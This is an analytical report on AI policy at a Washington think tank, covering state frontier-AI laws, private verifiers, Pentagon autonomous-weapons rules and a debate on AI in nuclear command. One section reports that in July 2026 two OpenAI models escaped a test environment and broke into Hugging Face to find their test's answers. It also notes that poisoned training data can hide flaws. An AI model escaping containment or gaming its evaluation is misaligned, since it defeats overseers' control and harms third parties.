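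But one state's requirement can bind the whole industry. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires outside audits, and a company cannot easily have a model audited only for Illinois. Caroli and Mehta found that lawmakers agree less on requiring audits than on the four common duties.

| Measure | Outside evaluation of frontier models |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
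| New York RAISE Act | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required |
| Michigan HB 4668 (not yet law) | Required |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator |

The Illinois law also puts duties on evaluators, who are often independent researchers. The report warns that penalties could drive them out of a field that is only beginning to form, but it does not call for repealing the law.

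Caroli and Mehta are more favorable to binding rules in general. They cite a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. In a separate rating of risk management, the best company scored 34 percent. They discuss Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit its Mythos model to vetted organizations because of the model's hacking ability. No authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and another company might have released the model. They conclude that only binding law can guarantee such restraint, and they expect the case for such a law to grow stronger. They add that even well-designed mandates may not prevent a catastrophe, since skilled attackers can often get around current safeguards.

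Caroli and Mehta also think American legislators should consider a power like that of Europe's AI Office, which can extend Europe's strictest duties to smaller models that it considers dangerous. Those duties otherwise start at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, from companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Caroli and Mehta estimate that only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, meet SB 53's limits. This count is probably too low, because it relies on outside estimates of training compute and companies publish little about it.

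Mehta does not think approval before release would be enough. The joint report quotes him as writing earlier in 2026 that licensing or pretesting "can only be part of the story," because models change and need monitoring after release. The quotation probably comes from a May 18 CSIS commentary that ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Licensing Comes Full Circle* (2026) summarizes. The White House was then considering an order modeled on drug approval, and the commentary argued that AI needed its own rules. The June order only set up voluntary testing. Mehta's reaction appears in the title of a Bloomberg interview listed in CSIS's *Aalok Mehta*, "Trump AI Order Replicates Existing AI Efforts."

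### Who would check the checkers?

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that checks AI developers against set standards. The idea draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's work on regulatory markets. Its best-known advocate is the nonprofit Fathom, which calls it "outcomes and market-based" in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*.

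In Hadfield's design, the government decides what developers must achieve, such as keeping the risk that a model helps make a biological weapon below some level. It then licenses private verifiers that can show they have a sound way to check this. A developer hires a verifier and gives it access to the developer's models and records. The verifier runs tests, grants or refuses approval, and checks again as the model changes. The government supervises the verifiers and can revoke their licenses. A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the state attorney general approve the verifiers, and would have given developers that passed some protection in lawsuits.

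The obvious objection is that developers in a hurry will hire lenient verifiers, and strict ones will lose business. Revoking licenses helps only if the government can tell which verifiers are lenient, which is hard when the harm is a rare catastrophe, because a careless verifier could go for years without a visible failure. Reports of near misses would help, as would letting the government assign verifiers to developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government must approve any private verifier and keep its own power to act when one fails. Penalties for careless verifiers are another remedy, but Caroli and Mehta's worry about Illinois applies to those too.

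Mehta has given the idea plenty of attention but has not clearly endorsed it. In August 2026 he hosted Fathom's president, who argued for it in *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*. The joint report notes that Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions. It also treats the model's inclusion in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, as a sign that federal and state approaches are converging. The draft would impose duties on frontier developers and preempt state laws on AI development for three years, a bargain similar to the one Mehta had asked for in December. California's legislature had passed SB 813 by early September, according to *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, the notes to another of his episodes.

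### The escaped agents and the calls to slow down

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were searching for the answers to their test. Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents within weeks, according to *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), the notice for an event Mehta moderated on August 24.

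Mehta published his own response that day in *Out of Bounds* (2026). According to CSIS's description of the commentary, the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in both the companies' cybersecurity and the regulation of AI. Observatorio Global's *Out of Bounds*, a summary from a Mexican university, ends by calling for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing and stronger evaluation requirements. This is the summary's wording, so it is only indirect evidence of what Mehta recommended. The incident supports his doubts about licensing, because the models escaped during testing, before any decision to release them.

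On July 28, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the U.S. government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Mehta discussed the appeal in *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, but the episode notes do not show whether he agreed with it. He supports legal limits on releasing dangerous models, but a company could obey those limits and keep training stronger models, so his support for them does not show whether he favors pacing development.

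His main publication that autumn was a September 21 report with Christopher Collins on global AI governance and the U.S.-China summit. In October his podcast covered more cyber incidents, Trump's new AI task force and a draft safety bill from Anthropic.

### A change of emphasis

Both directors justify safety measures by arguing that people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. Allen makes this argument by comparing safety measures to brakes, and Mehta by warning about public distrust. Both also want countries' rules to be compatible. They differ most clearly in subject matter. Allen wrote mostly about chips and military competition, while Mehta has concentrated on what Congress and the states should require of developers.

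The center addressed AI regulation from the start. In June 2023, two months after it opened, Senator Chuck Schumer launched his plan for AI legislation at CSIS, and in July the center published a commentary on existential risk from AI, according to its page *Wadhwani AI Center*. Allen hosted Fathom to discuss SB 813 and private governance in *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), more than a year before Mehta's episode on the same idea. Caroli was also writing on AI governance for the center before Mehta arrived. Mehta has changed the emphasis by arguing for particular laws under his own name, though he also had more reason to do so, since the order against state laws came in his second month and the agents escaped the following summer.

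## What do CSIS's leaders say about AI in weapons and nuclear command?

The two men who have run CSIS since 2000 have said little publicly about AI in weapons. Hamre dealt with weapons programs for much of his career, but he is not known for arguing about how much autonomy a weapon should have.

Dunford's best-known remarks on AI are about who benefits from it. At a hearing on March 14, 2019, Senator Josh Hawley asked Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about Google's work in China. Dunford agreed that it indirectly helped China's military, then added, "It's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military," according to *Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct Benefit” to China’s Military* (2019), from Hawley's office.

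Google replied that it did not work directly with China's military. Dunford rejected that defense a week later, in an interview described in Nextgov's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019). He said a company doing business in China typically has to accept a Communist Party cell, and its intellectual property then reaches China's military. He expected American AI work in China to strengthen the party's control over the population as well as the armed forces, and cited the treatment of the Uighurs. Several thousand Google employees had protested the company's role in Project Maven, which uses AI to sort U.S. military surveillance video.

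Dunford described a plausible way for technology to leak, but the published accounts of his remarks don't identify any Google technology that had leaked that way. His reasoning resembles Allen's case for denying AI chips to civilian buyers in China. It doesn't show what he thinks about autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, and he was speaking as a serving officer seven years before he took over CSIS.

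### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Allen showed in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that Pentagon policy did not require a human in the loop, that is, a person who must approve an action before a machine carries it out. Many American officers believe it does. Allen quoted two who had the policy wrong, an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements and a four-star general.

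The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets, but it attacks only those that a person has selected. Neither definition depends on AI. Allen's example is Israel's Harpy, a decades-old drone that circles an area for up to nine hours, compares radar signals with a stored library and attacks the source of any signal that matches. A missile that uses AI only to steer itself does not count as autonomous.

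The 2012 text exempted some weapons, including cyber weapons. Anyone who wanted to develop another kind of autonomous weapon had to meet 11 extra requirements and persuade the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and two under secretaries to certify it. Allen wrote that no part of the Pentagon had ever tried, so Dunford apparently never had to rule on such a weapon as chairman. Allen took the lack of applicants as perhaps the best proof of how demanding the review was. His own examples suggest another explanation, that officers don't ask to build weapons they think are forbidden.

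Allen thought the directive had most of the important details right and needed clarification more than a rewrite. One problem was that a machine learning model needs retraining on new data as the battlefield changes, and nobody could keep the weapon current if every update required a full senior review. He proposed that reviewers approve the process for updating and testing the model, and specify which new features would need another review.

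The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a system that changes through machine learning must be tested again. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before development and three before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need." Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which they can do by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, without controlling each shot. Allen told Defense One (2023) that the Pentagon wanted a high bar "but not a ban." Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, also denies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that there is a human-in-the-loop rule.

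On June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, so Allen's account may not fit the next version. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In June, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Wadhwani AI Center proposed widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Their proposal, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, drew on Russian and Ukrainian drones and command systems.

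### Allen on talks with China's military

Even perfect testing of American weapons would not protect anyone from a fault in a Chinese one. Allen imagined a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI and wrongly reports an American surprise attack. China would then start a war, believing it was counterattacking.

In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by CSIS in May 2022, Allen disclosed that while he worked at the Pentagon, it twice asked China's military to discuss the risks of military AI. Both times the Chinese side refused to put the subject on the agenda. The U.S. government had never acknowledged this publicly, even as Chinese officials and state media called for diplomacy on military AI. Allen gave little weight to statements from China's foreign ministry because it cannot speak for the military, which answers to the Communist Party. He also doubted that China had much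 reason to talk, since it already got credit for proposing dialogue and learned a good deal from American openness.

Allen's account is firsthand, but it doesn't establish why China refused. China's position later moved at a higher level, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says this took "a year of grinding diplomacy." The agreement is compatible with Allen's analysis, because Xi leads both the state and the party and can commit the military, which the foreign ministry cannot do. But it falls well short of the talks between the two militaries that Allen wanted, which could have covered how each side tests its warning systems.

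### The debate on nuclear command

On January 24, 2025, PONI held a debate, moderated by Williams, on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3. In the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), both speakers accepted that nuclear weapons must always be available to the president and never be used by accident or without authorization. They disagreed about whether AI could meet that standard.

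Sarah Mineiro, a nonresident CSIS associate who runs Tanagra Enterprises, spoke for the motion. She favored using AI almost everywhere in NC3 except to release weapons automatically, and admitted to exaggerating a little for the occasion. She said the United States already used AI to design computer chips and to process data from missile-warning sensors. She also said AI could give leaders more time to think. An intercontinental missile leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response, and part of that goes to working out what the sensors have detected and where it is heading. Faster analysis leaves the president more of that time. Finally, she argued that AI improves planning, war games and exercises.

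Mineiro's point about current use is weaker than it sounds, because she chose a legal definition of AI that covers both ordinary prediction software and modern language models. Success with signal processing is little evidence of how well a language model would do the same job. She herself did not want generative AI to help draft a nuclear response.

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), spoke against the motion. He recalled that in 2003 the highly automated Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its operators were nominally in control, but they did not understand how the system would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Scharre argued that AI would be worse in a nuclear crisis because it learns from examples, and nobody has examples of nuclear war. Users might come to trust it because it worked well in peacetime, only for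 it to fail when they needed it most. An adversary could also feed it false signals, or corrupt its training data in a way that stayed hidden until the adversary could use the flaw.

The speakers agreed more than the motion suggests. Scharre accepted AI that identifies mobile missile launchers in images but rejected a system that predicts a surprise attack. Mineiro wanted AI mostly in the early stages, when analysts collect and sort data. They disagreed mainly about using AI to analyze an apparent attack already under way. Scharre responded to her argument about time by saying that leaders might spend the extra minutes wondering whether to believe the algorithm.

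One of Scharre's examples supports the other side's argument. In 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and unknowingly flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Chris Andrews, a fellow at National Defense University who questioned both speakers, suggested that an automated alert could have caught the mistake. Scharre agreed that such simple checks could help.

### What Petrov knew

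Scharre's main historical case was a false alarm in 1983. Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, received a warning of five incoming American missiles. As Scharre told it, Petrov thought a real surprise attack would involve far more than five. He also knew that the Soviet warning satellites were new and that new technology often fails. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

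Invented numbers can illustrate how much that reasoning mattered. Suppose that the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites detect every attack, and that they give a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. False alarms then outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1. Suppose also that half of all false alarms show about five missiles, but only 1 in 100 real attacks would. The odds against a five-missile warning being real are then about 5,000 to 1. But in a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given night might be 1 in 100, the same warning would be real about one time in six.

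A computer can do this arithmetic better than a frightened officer, but it needs the right numbers. Engineers can estimate how often satellites give false alarms in peacetime, but nobody can measure how likely an attack is on a given night or how many missiles it would involve. Someone has to judge that, either an officer that night or an engineer who built the assumption into the software years earlier.

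The case gives only limited support to either speaker. Petrov caught a machine's error, but another officer might have passed the warning on. AI that only processed the satellite data faster would have delivered the false alarm sooner, while AI that checked that data against other sensors might have given Petrov another reason to doubt it.

### Which premises still hold in 2026?

Scharre's claim that AI cannot understand context is much less convincing now. A 2026 language model can easily explain why five missiles would make a strange first strike. But Petrov's story is almost certainly in its training data, so a correct answer about that case is poor evidence of how the model would perform in a crisis that nobody has written about.

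His point about training data still holds, because there is no record of a nuclear war to learn from. Simulations can supply artificial examples, but these depend on the designers' assumptions about how leaders would behave. His worries about control and tampering look stronger than they did in January 2025. The OpenAI models' escape in July and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos make it riskier to assume that a capable model will stay within its assigned role or that an attacker cannot reach it, although neither involved a nuclear system.

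Mineiro's argument about time also still holds, since missiles are no slower than before and computers now analyze data faster. Her confidence that the Pentagon would introduce AI responsibly has less support. In Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists says that, as far as his group can tell, the Pentagon has no standing guidance on AI in NC3.

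Congress may set some rules. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The draft is therefore close to Mineiro's position and leaves most of Scharre's concerns to the Pentagon.

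### A human decision based on a machine's advice

Scharre welcomed the Biden-Xi agreement as a "huge diplomatic win." The agreement keeps a person in charge of the final order, but it does not cover the information that person receives beforehand. A president might see a screen showing 40 incoming missiles, a confidence level of 95 percent and three possible responses. If software counted the missiles, calculated the confidence and chose the responses, it would already have determined most of what the decision depends on. Similarly, the Patriot operators had formal authority over a system they did not understand well enough to correct.

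Mineiro said that the person who makes the decision is accountable, and that in a nuclear launch everyone knows who that is. Williams asked whether anyone could always trace responsibility if something went wrong after AI had helped shape that person's understanding of the situation. Mineiro said no. Holding the president accountable would not help the president spot a faulty warning in time.

Scharre said it would be a "gamechanger" if people could see inside a model and find out why it gave an answer. A model's own explanation is less useful, since it may not give the real reason. He also wanted the government to work out what human control means in practice. Effective guidance would probably have to specify which judgments about an attack a machine may make, and what evidence officials must be able to check without the machine. The Senate draft partly meets this need for military AI in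 general by requiring records of how systems select targets.

### Williams's own position

Williams's questions as moderator do not show which side she favored. In closing, she suggested that a human-in-the-loop pledge might be a topic for new arms control talks, which Trump and Vladimir Putin had both shown interest in. She noted that Russia had historically been reluctant to make such a pledge.

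She is more hopeful in her *Washington Quarterly* article on AI and nuclear stability than Scharre was, but the article does not commit her to Mineiro's broad program. None of the recent publications that CSIS lists under her name has a title about AI in NC3. They deal mostly with nuclear testing, Iran, China's arsenal and the end of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces. She wrote in February 2026 that the treaty's expiration might be an opportunity for a new era of arms control.

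PONI had studied warning technology before Williams arrived. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), her predecessor Rebecca Hersman and colleagues examined how new sensors and data processing could affect decisions in a nuclear crisis. They valued better information but warned that collecting it could provoke the other side. Andrews raised a related concern in the 2025 debate when he asked how adversaries would react if they thought they were losing a race to put AI into NC3.

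### Plutonium for data centers

Williams has also written about AI's electricity use. On May 23, 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop diluting and burying surplus weapons plutonium and to offer it to companies as reactor fuel, partly to power AI data centers. The plan involved about 20 metric tons. At the last official count, in 2012, the United States had 99.5 tons, including 66 tons of surplus.

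In CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, published that October, Williams worried most about the capacity to handle plutonium. Only a few sites can do so, including Los Alamos, Pantex and Savannah River, and renewing American warheads requires the same sites and workers. Gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, were also in short supply. Making reactor fuel could therefore delay the warhead program even if there were enough plutonium for both.

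Colman (2025) reported in *Democrats alarmed as Trump eyes weapons material to fuel nuclear reactors* that the administration was considering using plutonium central to the weapons stockpile as reactor fuel. Williams could not see why the administration would need this plutonium, because 34 tons of surplus had already been set aside for reactor fuel under an agreement with Russia that had since collapsed.

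She did not reject the plan, but she wanted the administration to pair it with more money for the national laboratories and a commitment to modernize the arsenal and, if necessary, expand it. She also considered nuclear proliferation a serious risk that the administration had not addressed. Critics in Congress put the cost of processing the plutonium at $49 billion, compared with $20 billion for disposal. An earlier attempt to turn it into fuel had also proved too expensive. Williams dates the cancellation of that attempt to the end of the Obama administration, but *Trump Push into Highly Dangerous Plutonium Unlikely to Fix US Nuclear Fuel* says the first Trump administration ended it in 2018. The same article quotes Greg Piefer, the head of SHINE Technologies, who argues that burning weapons plutonium is among the most responsible things to do with it.

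The plan would produce a modest amount of electricity. Splitting a gram of plutonium releases roughly a megawatt-day of heat, so using up all 20 tons would produce only about as much electricity as existing American reactors generate in a little over two months. The case for the plan therefore depends more on getting rid of the plutonium, or on starting up new kinds of reactors, than on powering data centers.
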